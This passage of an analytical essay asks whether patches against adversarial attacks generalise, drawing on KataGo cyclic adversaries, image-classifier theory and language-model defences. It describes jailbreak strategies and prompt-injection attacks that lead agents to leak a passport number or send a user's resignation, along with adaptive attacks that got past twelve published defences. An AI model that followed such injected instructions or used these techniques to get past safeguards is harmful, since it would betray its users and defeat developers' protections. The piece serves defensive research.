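Tseng and colleagues report that the ninth adversary needed only 26 per cent of the computation used for the patched KataGo, but also that attacking took 18 times as much computation as defending. The first figure is based on the adversary's entire training, 7,337 GPU-days, and everything that went into the patched program, 28,296 GPU-days. Most of the program's total had gone into originally teaching KataGo to play Go. The second figure covers only the nine rounds, in which the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and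 the patches 282.

The often-quoted figure of 8 per cent, for the compute needed to attack the networks that KataGo's own developers patched, is also easy to misread. It appears to compare the adversary's extra training, about 1,450 GPU-days, with all of KataGo's training since December 2022, about 18,400 GPU-days. Nearly all of KataGo's training in that period was ordinary practice. If 0.3 per cent of it went into positions from the attacks, the patch took only about 55 GPU-days, far less than the attack.

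Patching a known attack took much less compute than finding a new one. In the ninth round, the patch took 85 GPU-days and the next attack took 1,005. If each side had a hundred GPUs, the patch would take less than a day and the attack about ten days. By the earlier exposure formula, the defenders would have to detect each new attack within about nine days to keep exposure below half.

The patches also seem to have left attackers with fewer options. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside every ring, and Tseng and colleagues suspect it did so because other versions no longer worked reliably. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary needed more computation to achieve each gain in win rate against a patched network than against an unpatched one.

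These compute requirements may not apply to other attackers and defenders. In the nine-round experiment, the defenders could train against the attacking program itself. A developer who has only the records of a few lost games would have to construct training positions by hand, as KataGo's developers did. Attackers sometimes need much less compute. One of the two adversaries trained against only the final version needed 211 GPU-days of training beyond the original cyclic adversary.

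A person who has studied an attack may be able to use it without any computation. Pelrine copied the large oblong ring and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. The adversary trained against that network was harder to imitate, and Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. Pelrine could carry out the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit, and failed at 256 and 512 visits.

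### A different architecture

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mainly combined information from neighbouring points on the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety from local patterns, a method that would fail for a long ring. Other Go programs with the same weakness also used convolutional networks, or probably did.

To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues built a program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play, without positions from any attack. At 65,536 visits it played at about the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professional players.

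Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won only 2.5 per cent of games against the new transformer program at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training against the transformer, it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack at 65,536 visits, and found it the easiest of the programs to beat.

One test position shows how specific the error is. The researchers set up a ring on a small 11-by-11 board, in a position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7 per cent, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly too.

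Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the problem, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) describes one candidate, ResTNet, which alternates transformer blocks with the kind of blocks KataGo used. The paper reports progress on circular patterns as well as stronger play. According to Tseng and colleagues, an earlier paper on ResTNet found it more robust than a similar-sized convolutional network but still vulnerable to some of the original cyclic positions.

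### Why rings are hard to learn

Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. A program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same strengths and mistakes. If neither side detects that a ring is in danger, neither will attack it, and the program can keep winning practice games without correcting the error. Adding positions from an attack to the training data provides the missing examples, but only for versions of the attack that developers already know.

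David Wu, who created KataGo, gives a more detailed explanation in *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a Go Magic interview published in March 2026. Go players judge whether a group can survive partly by its "eyes", empty points inside it that the opponent can't fill. As a rough rule, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. This rule usually works for ordinary groups but can fail for a ring, where two apparently false eyes may keep the group alive. Wu says this fools people at first too, but they soon understand once somebody explains it. The network seems to need examples of many combinations, such as rings of various sizes with different numbers of empty points around them.

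In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the research team's online summary of the work, Wu also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the particular ring an adversary builds. The number of possible variations is enormous, and an adversary that has found one that works gains little by finding another. A patch based on the adversary's games may therefore cover only a small part of what a new search could find.

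Tseng and colleagues suggest two main ways to improve the defences. One is to develop attack methods that need less compute, so that developers can train against many more attacks than nine rounds provide. Finding the attacks took most of the compute in their own defence. The other is to change how the program learns, either by training it against a varied population of opponents or by using a method like the one behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, which aims for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. They also mention defences that keep updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, whereas all their adversaries trained against a fixed program. They tested none of these proposals.

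### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's training run was still active in July 2026 and had produced more than 95 million training games. Its public log for 2025 and 2026 lists new networks, including a much larger one in April 2026, but no tests against cyclic or gift attacks. The strength ratings on the same site come from games between KataGo networks. If the networks all misjudge the same rings of stones, they will rarely exploit this mistake against each other, so it will have little effect on the ratings.

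In the March 2026 interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, thanks to the added examples. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved" and expected the network to continue to misevaluate some unusual combinations.

Later in 2026, KataGo released a major new network design based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but doesn't mention rings. Tseng and colleagues' transformer failed, which is a reason not to assume that the new design solves the problem, although their program was much weaker and wasn't trained on attack positions.

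## Patches to language models

People who attack a language model have far more freedom than KataGo's attackers, because they can write anything, either in their own prompt (a jailbreak) or in an email or web page that the model will read (an indirect prompt injection). But developers run most leading models on their own servers, so they can watch for attacks as people try them and update a model for every user at once.

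### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose in *Rapid Response* that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each family after seeing a few examples, whereas most jailbreak research looks for a defence that will hold from the start. Their results are the strongest evidence for patching language models.

Peng and colleagues used six published jailbreak strategies. Two use a second language model to attack the first, either by refining a prompt or by steering a conversation step by step. The other four disguise the harmful request as a different kind of task, write it in code, ask the model to adopt looser rules, or fill the prompt with examples of a model complying. For each strategy, the researchers produced three sets of attacks, each covering 100 harmful requests not used in the other sets. The first set supplied examples for the defences to learn from.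 The second tested the defences against the same strategies on new requests. The third tested them against altered versions of the strategies, such as one with a different code, to imitate attackers who adapt to a patch.

A single example is very little to train on, so they had a language model write about 1,000 imitations for each strategy, covering a range of harmful requests. This is much like pasting the truck's sticker into hundreds of other scenes. Many of the imitations strayed from the original attack but were still useful.

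They then tried five defences on GPT-4o and two small open language models. Each model had a guard, a separate language model that classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe before the main model receives it.

| Defence | How it uses the examples and imitations | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Trains the guard on them, along with ordinary prompts | Best on both the same and the altered strategies |
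| Text-matching rules | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks but not a list of ordinary prompts | Strong on the same strategies, noticeably weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding classifier | Turns each prompt into a list of numbers and trains a simple classifier on the lists | Noticeably weaker on altered strategies |
| Guard with examples | Shows the guard the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt | Held up better than the rules on altered strategies |
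| Protective suffix | Adds a reminder to the user's prompt, written to defeat a similar known attack | Sometimes did better on altered strategies, but gained little from more imitations |

Fine-tuning the guard on one example per strategy cut the average success rate of attacks using the same strategies by 99.6 per cent, a factor of more than 240. It cut the rate for altered strategies by 93.6 per cent, a factor of more than 15. The larger factor depends on very few successes. Six strategies, 100 requests and three models make 1,800 attempts, so even if every attempt had worked before the patch, only about seven would have worked afterwards. A few more successes would have made the factor much smaller, though the patch would still look very effective.

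Much of the gain came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard on many copies of the original example, attacks succeeded about 12 per cent of the time, averaged over both test sets. With the full number of imitations, the rate was about 1.3 per cent. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, but less consistently.

All five defences made the system refuse more harmless requests, with the smallest increase for the fine-tuned guard. Peng and colleagues consider the increase acceptable, but they give the rates only as curves on a graph. They measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real user prompts that also supplied the ordinary prompts for training. They point out that the guard may have done well partly because it had adjusted to that collection. WildChat also excludes prompts that automatic filters had marked as inappropriate, so it probably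 contains few of the borderline requests that a jailbreak guard is most likely to block by mistake, such as a novelist's questions about a poisoning.

### What the guard has not faced

The result for unaltered strategies is a success at the "same attack, new input" level. The altered strategies are a harder test, but Peng and colleagues chose the alterations themselves, without feedback from the patched guard. They generated the attacks as fixed sets and don't describe rerunning an attack method on the patched guard anywhere in the paper or its appendices. The 15-fold reduction therefore doesn't show success against a re-optimised attack. They say that attackers who know how the system learns may be able to design attacks around it, and call for more research.

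Their method also needs somebody to notice the jailbreak. They assume that the developer can recognise a successful attack from the model's answer, though only after the user has received it. Rapid response shortens the patching time P in the exposure formula but not the detection time D. They add that if a single answer can do serious harm, rapid response alone may not be enough.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

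In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations ran the kind of test missing from *Rapid Response* on twelve other defences. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work, adapted it to the defence and ran it with plenty of computing power. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past some of the defences by hand.

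| Defence | What it does | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective text to the prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Retrains the model against injections | 100% |
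| MetaSecAlign | Retrains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

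The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's published figure was 2 per cent, from a fixed set of attacks. When Nasr and colleagues ran that fixed set against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. On a selection of cases tried by both the automated search and the people in the competition, the search succeeded in 69 per cent and the people, taken together, in all of them.

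The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence faced a different test. But retraining is close to what a developer does after finding an attack, and all three retrained models failed almost completely. Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern as in image classifiers, where only training on freshly computed attacks helped much.

None of the twelve defenses is the guard from *Rapid Response*, which might have done better. The most similar are the filters. The makers of Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard fine-tuned them on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks, which is also how Peng and colleagues patched their guard. But these three filters use a smaller, older kind of language model, and the attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which the public normally can't. A determined attacker would probably get past the patched guard too, but nobody has published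 how often. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they stop unskilled attackers.

Nasr and colleagues chose not to measure how much work a successful attack takes. They argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day, and that evaluations should assume an attacker with at least that much computing power. This is a normal standard in computer security, but a company deciding whether to ship a patch may also want to know how long an attack takes.

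### Retraining Gemini

Google DeepMind has published one of the few comparisons of old and new attacks on a patched commercial model. Shi and colleagues began with a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences against injections. They tried to make it send a user's private information, such as a passport number, to an attacker when the user asked for a summary of an email or a calendar event. In every setting, at least one of their three attack methods produced an injection that worked on more than 70 per cent of test cases. Developing a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

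Shi and colleagues next tested eight defences for the model against each of the three attack methods, once using injections developed without the defence and once using new ones developed against it. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the new injections did at least as well as the old ones. In the other eight they did worse, although the attacker had more information. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the attacker's search confusing feedback without removing the weakness, as gradient masking does in image classifiers. A tester who tries only new attacks can therefore miss a weakness that the old ones would have exposed.

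To defend Gemini 2.5 against prompt injections, Google DeepMind trained the model itself. The team generated thousands of successful injections in varied conversations and paired each with a response in which the model ignored the injection and continued the user's task. The training included the email-sending tool but left out the calendar tool, so the team could test whether the resistance extended to a tool not used in training.

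Injections developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded on that model 92 per cent of the time. They succeeded on Gemini 2.5 18 per cent of the time, even though the test used five tools that were absent from the training. The researchers then reran the attack methods on the new model. The table shows each attack's success rate at stealing a passport number and the number of queries it needed to reach its best result.

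| Tool | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% (2,700 queries) | 53.6% (2,160) |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% (540) | 40.8% (1,560) |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% (12,519) | 4.2% (12,519) |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% (4,320) | 94.6% (2,160) |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% (16,740) | 59.6% (12,480) |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% (125,188) | 0% |

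The average success rate fell from 89 to 42 per cent, so the patch gave some protection against attacks found by a new search. It protected best against Beam Search, which produces strings of random-looking text. TAP and Actor Critic, which write injections in ordinary language, remained effective. An attacker will choose whichever method works best, and the best method's success rate fell from almost 100 to 54 per cent for email but only from 100 to 95 per cent for the calendar. On the calendar, TAP reached its result with half as many queries as before the patch.

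The training may have helped more than these figures suggest. Gemini 2.5 is more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues think this probably made it easier to attack in ordinary language, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's. They found no loss of general ability from the training. The version of Gemini that people use also has safeguards outside the model, which these tests left out. Still, Shi and colleagues write that they would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Gemini 2.5's resistance if they had tested it only on the old injections.

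### A patching cycle for a browser agent

OpenAI routinely patches ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which an AI agent can read pages, click and type for the user. Within days of the browser's launch in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that people on social media were demonstrating successful prompt injections, and that OpenAI had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns.

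OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the cycle worked by December. The company trained a language model to attack the agent. This attacker tries an injection in a simulator, receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection before settling on a final version. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, adjusts the monitoring and other safeguards, and sends the update to users. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a malicious email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

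OpenAI looks for weaknesses with its own attacker, so it doesn't have to wait for somebody to attack a user, as the developers in *Rapid Response* do. If it patches a weakness before outsiders discover it, users are never exposed to that attack. OpenAI also has an advantage in the search, since outsiders can't see the agent's private reasoning or use as much computing power.

The benefit depends on whether the internal attacker finds the same weaknesses that outsiders would. OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies that had appeared neither in the company's human red-teaming campaign nor in outside reports. This suggests that the attacker can find new strategies, but also that different searches find different attacks, so outsiders may have some that the internal attacker missed.

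OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell from its account how well the patch resists a new search for attacks. The company expects attackers to keep adapting and considers prompt injection, much like online scams, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It says it aims to make attacks steadily more difficult and expensive.

### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has the best public figures on whether attacks are becoming more difficult. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests of leading models. The institute's red team measures how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's safety rules that works across many requests. Between one generation of models and the next, the time rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. The red team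 still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives more detail. For some models, the time went from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The effort also varied widely by subject. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with openly available weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. (Anyone who downloads a model can also leave out its filters, and a developer can't patch copies that people already have.)

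General capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance across the models tested. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' engineering work on safeguards, but the gap between biology and other subjects suggests that this work mainly protects the area it was aimed at.

### Holding back a release

A developer can also delay a model's release until its filters are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of someone using a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei writes that the company recently paused general release of new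 frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thinks more capable models need.

The six-week delay in that headline is a separate measure. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model from November to January.

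Anthropic researchers helped write *Rapid Response*, so the company knows the case for patching after release well. Its decision is consistent with the paper's warning about attacks that need to work only once. A filter that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for a new one, even if both take the same seven hours to jailbreak, because the attacker gains more from jailbreaking the new model.

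### Whether extra effort counts as generalisation

It is more useful to treat resistance at the re-optimised level as a matter of degree than to require that no new search can succeed. We can then count a patch as partly generalising if the same attack method, run again on the patched model, succeeds less often or requires more resources. Under the stricter standard, a patch that an attacker can defeat in seven hours has failed, and so has almost every patch to an image classifier or Go program.

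Retrained Gemini meets this description for email, where the best attack's success rate fell by almost half, but hardly meets it for the calendar. The institute's 40-fold increase is harder to interpret because it compares generations of models rather than one model before and after a patch. Developers may also have added new filters, trained the model differently or started banning suspicious accounts, and the figures don't separate the effects of these changes. The increase is good evidence that safeguards as a whole have improved, but only weak evidence that patching known jailbreaks was the reason.

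How much the extra hours help people who rely on a model depends on how fast the developer responds. The exposure formula from the RAND discussion gives a rough estimate. This table uses invented response times and the two attacker times from Davies's talk.

| Time to detect and patch a jailbreak | Exposure if a new one takes 10 minutes | Exposure if a new one takes 7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 92% | 22% |
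| 2 days | Over 99% | 87% |
| 11 days | Over 99% | 97% |

Making the attacker work 42 times as long removes most of the exposure if the developer needs two hours to patch an attack, but barely matters if the developer needs 11 days. Rapid patching and resistance to attack are therefore much more useful together than separately. This is an argument for the kind of cycle OpenAI describes, provided the company can also detect attacks on real users within hours.

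The calculation assumes that every new jailbreak takes as long to find as the first. Nobody seems to have measured this for language models. The next one could take longer if the patch removed the easiest approach, or much less time if the attacker only needs to adjust the old prompt.

Seven hours is also how long it took specialists. Most people who want a forbidden answer would take longer or give up, so the added effort probably prevents much casual misuse. But a jailbreak is text, so one person who finds it can pass it to thousands of others, who then need only a minute each. A widely shared jailbreak is easier for the developer to notice, but a small group that keeps one private may be able to use it for weeks.

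Automation could also make hours of human work a poor measure of what an attack costs. OpenAI trains its automated attacker from its most advanced language models and expects the attacker to improve as those models do. Other people can build automated attackers too, but they can't see the agent's reasoning as OpenAI can. An attack that takes a specialist a full working day may then cost only the computation, which was already below $10 for the undefended Gemini 2.0.

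## Why a patch for one attack leaves others open

Image classifiers, Go programs and chatbots work very differently, but researchers who attack them again after a patch usually find another way in. The common explanation rests on four claims:

1. A model has very many directions in which a small change to the input flips its output.
2. A few adversarial examples identify only a few of those directions.
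3. Training on the examples removes the weakness they show, but not the cause they share.
4. The attacker picks the next attack after the developer has picked the patch.

Most of the evidence comes from images, where a direction is a list of how much to change each pixel. For Go and text, the first two claims are closer to analogies.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, begin with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means one answer and a negative total the other. If an attacker adds a change η to the input x, the total becomes

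w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

If an attacker can change each input by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to move every input by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. With n inputs and weights of average size m, this changes the weighted sum by εmn. The effect grows with the number of inputs while the change to each stays the same size, so an attacker can greatly change the model's output for a large photograph without visibly altering any part of it.

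Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers make neural networks behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. They tested this with an attack that treats the network as linear. It computes the gradient once, then changes every pixel's value by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. A digit classifier got 89.4 per cent of the altered pictures wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

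The linear account is false if taken literally. It implies that a picture and its adversarial version should lie on the same linear piece of a network made of many such pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks of this kind and found that the two lay on different pieces, and that the network was significantly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random direction. But small effects can still add up in a network that isn't linear throughout, and the argument about patches depends only on that.

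### Two patches for a toy model

For example, a linear model might have 1,000 inputs and weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. On one picture, the correct answer has a score of 1, and each input contributes 0.001 of that. An attacker can change any input by 0.25, which lowers the score by 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 if the change is in the right direction. After 400 such changes the score is zero, and the 401st flips the answer.

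The developer recovers this adversarial example and considers two patches. The first makes the model memorise the pattern, so it answers correctly whenever those particular 401 inputs have changed. The attacker can then change a different set of 401 inputs, of which there are more than 10²⁹⁰.

The second patch makes the model ignore those 401 inputs. This stops the old attack, but the ignored inputs also contributed 0.401 to the correct score. The remaining 599 inputs give a score of only 0.599, which an attacker can flip by changing 240 of them, so the patched model is easier to attack than the original. If the developer repeats the procedure, 359 inputs remain and 144 changes are enough. Each change cancels the contributions of two and a half inputs, so the attacker always needs to change just over 40 per cent of the inputs the model still uses.

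The toy model leaves out several things that help real defenders. All its inputs are equally fragile, whereas a photograph of a truck also contains more robust evidence, such as the truck's overall shape, and training can make a model rely more on that evidence. The toy model is also strictly linear. If it instead took a majority vote of its inputs, the 599 unaltered inputs would outnumber the 401 altered ones, and the attacker would have to alter 501.

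The figure of 10²⁹⁰ also exaggerates the variety of attacks. Two sets of 401 inputs chosen at random share about 160, so a patch that recognised anything similar to the first pattern might catch some of the others. A better measure is the number of attacks that share no inputs with each other.

### Counting independent directions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted adversarial directions that are perpendicular to one another, so none is a mixture of the others. Their count starts from the gradient, which gives the most damaging direction. If an attacker needs only a fraction α of that direction's effect, up to 1/α² perpendicular directions are damaging enough, as long as the model has that many inputs. An attacker who needs a fifth of the maximum effect has up to 25 such directions, and one who needs a tenth has up to 100.

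A simple network that reads handwritten digits had an average of 44 directions per picture in which a change could fool it, and over 200 for the most vulnerable pictures. The total change allowed was fairly large, equivalent to shifting every pixel by 18 per cent of the range from black to white. An attacker can also combine these directions, since random mixtures of them fooled the network 99 per cent of the time. A convolutional network, which is more commonly used for images, had about 15 directions per picture, and mixtures fooled it 80 per cent of the time.

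The supply of adversarial examples is endless, but for these small networks they come from a few dozen independent directions, out of the 784 in a digit picture. A defender who could find all of these directions would have a manageable job, at least for one picture.

### What a few examples can teach

The training examples have to be well chosen. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on pictures altered by random noise as large as the attack's changes. The network still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of adversarial examples, about as many as without the training, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. Training on adversarial examples, recomputed as the network changed, cut that rate to 17.9 per cent.

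Even well-chosen examples may be too few. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and d numbers. Each number equals the label times a fixed value of typical size 1, plus random noise of size σ, roughly d^¼. The learner must estimate the fixed values. Multiplying a single example by its label gives a rough estimate of all of them, and using that estimate as the weights already classifies 99 per cent of new examples correctly, because the errors in the d weights mostly cancel out.

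Under attack, the errors in the model's weights add up. If the learner averages n examples, each weight is off by about σ/√n. A typical correct score is about d, and an attacker who shifts every number by ε can lower it by about ε · d · σ/√n. The score stays positive only if n is larger than ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. For a fixed ε, resisting attack therefore takes about √d times as much data as ordinary accuracy, or nearly 400 times as much for a photograph with 150,000 values. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can manage with much less. With too little data, every method does hardly better than guessing under attack.

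They found a similar gap in practice. A network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 withstood nearly all attacks on its training pictures, but was only 47 per cent accurate under attack on new ones. Far more data has helped since then. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a larger network on 300 million synthetic pictures and reached 74 per cent.

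The theorem is about ordinary training examples, so it doesn't establish how many adversarial examples a patch needs. The result also depends on the type of data. In a second problem, where every input is either +1 or −1, linear models again need far more data to resist attack. But a model that first rounds each input to the nearer of the two values needs no more than usual, because rounding removes small changes. Schmidt and colleagues think this is why digits, which are nearly black and white, are so much easier to defend than photographs.

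### Fragile cues that improve accuracy

If adversarial examples were isolated mistakes, a developer could hope to correct them one by one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them exploit something the model has good reason to use. They call any number computed from a picture a feature, f(x). With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change δ the attacker can make:

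useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robustly useful: average of the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

Every input in the toy model is useful but not robust, because it contributes 0.001 before the attack and −0.0015 after it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't penalize a model for using such features.

To check that real pictures contain useful but fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as another category, and then gave it that wrong label. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog was labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal ones.

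| How they chose the wrong label | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels (ordinary training) | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| At random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| By a fixed rule for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because a fixed rule always paired the visible content with the wrong label. A network that had learned from the visible content would have labelled real dogs as cats. This one must have learned from the faint alterations, so they contained information that also helps classify normal pictures.

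A narrow patch therefore looks unpromising. It teaches the model that one altered dog isn't a cat, but the same faint cues still help the model classify other pictures, where an attacker can manipulate them. The cues may also be hard to remove cleanly. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

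Some researchers dispute how far this explanation goes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are useful in the way natural features are. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of adversarial example exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of a particular set of weights that don't depend on any feature of the data. A patch has a better chance against a bug, because no useful cue leads the model to relearn the mistake. But changing the weights might also create new blind spots, and a developer with a single recovered example may not know which kind it is.

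Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how much adversarial training changes a digit classifier. They found how far an attacker has to move each image in the adversarial direction before the classifier's answer changes. For an undefended network, this distance was 1.64 units on average. It differed by 0.32 units for a second undefended network, and by 0.63 for a network that had received adversarial training. Even if the trained network takes the full 0.63 units more to fool, 2.27 units are enough, and the attack could use 5. The training moved the boundary between right and wrong answers, but not nearly far enough to stop the attack. They used an early form of adversarial training, and later versions do better.

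### Choosing after the patch

Full adversarial training aims to solve

minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ is the model's weights, L is the loss and δ is the attacker's change. The maximum comes inside the minimum, so the attacker responds to whatever weights the developer chooses. A patch based on recovered examples solves an easier problem, in which δ stays fixed at the old values. Once the developer has settled on new weights, the attacker can solve the maximum again. The result can't be worse for the attacker than reusing the old δ, provided the search is good enough, and it may be far better. This is how fresh patterns could still fool the VGG-F image classifier three times in four after its developers had trained it on ten old ones.

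Recomputing the adversarial examples during training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that their method adjusts the weights against the current attack but doesn't account for how the attack will change in response.

An attacker doesn't always need to see the patched model. In the proof by Schmidt and colleagues, the attacker chooses one fixed change for each label without looking at the classifier, and still defeats any model trained on too little data.

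### Attackers with fewer options

The toy attacker can change any input, but a person with a printed sticker can change only the part of the picture it covers. If the toy attacker could change only those first 401 inputs, the patch that ignored them would keep the score at 0.599 whatever the attacker did. Similarly, a detector that has learned to ignore a truck's roof is safe from stickers that can only go on the roof.

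The same patch can expose the model to an attacker it could previously withstand. Suppose an attacker can change any 300 inputs. This lowers the original model's score from 1 to 0.25, which isn't enough to defeat it, but changing 240 inputs is enough to defeat the patched model. Limits on area also matter less if the attacker can make bigger changes. If each input can change by 1 instead of 0.25, altering 101 of them defeats the original model. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) notes that researchers have known since 2014 that changing only some of the pixels can work.

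So physical limits help most when they rule out the same places, sizes and colours for every attacker. They also add difficulties that the toy example leaves out, as RAND's Jeep experiment showed.

A developer can also train on many attacks at once and hope to cover the whole family. *PubDef* (2023) describes when this should work for attacks that people develop on public models and then use on a different one. If the attacks lie close together, or in a space with few dimensions, a few examples are enough to represent them all. The researchers made 264 adversarial versions of each of several pictures and found some evidence that the attacks lie in a space with few dimensions, at least when they were developed on adversarially trained models.

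Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues found 15 independent directions that fooled their convolutional network, but only about two of them also fooled a second network. An attacker who can't query the patched model therefore has far fewer directions to choose from, and a varied training set might cover most of them. To stop an attacker who can query the model, the training set has to cover far more.

### Larger models

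A bigger model might learn more from each adversarial example. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They took language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and turned them into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. Their main attack uses gradients to choose ten tokens (short pieces of text) and adds them to the end of the prompt.

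Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably protect it. In film review classification, nearly every attack succeeded against the smallest model, and fewer than one in five succeeded against the largest. But in spam classification, making a model more than 50 times larger made it easier to attack.

The researchers then trained the models in rounds, each time adding 200 new attacks computed against the current version. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, so they learn more from each example, but they needed more computation in total.

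Whether they learn something more general depends on how far the new attack is from the old one:

| Attack after training | Result |
|---|---|
| A weaker search method, also adding text at the end | Protection carried over at every size |
| The same search, adding text 90 per cent of the way through the prompt | Large models kept most of their protection; small ones improved slowly or stalled |
| The same search, adding text at the start | No model was well protected |

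The last row shows a serious limitation. Moving the added text to the front is hardly a new idea, yet it was enough to get past the largest model. Larger models seem to generalise further, but not very far at these sizes.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep succeeding 2 per cent of the time with less than double the previous computation. This held at every model size they studied, but the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from models much smaller than today's leading ones, and the defender does worse when the attack differs from the one used in training.

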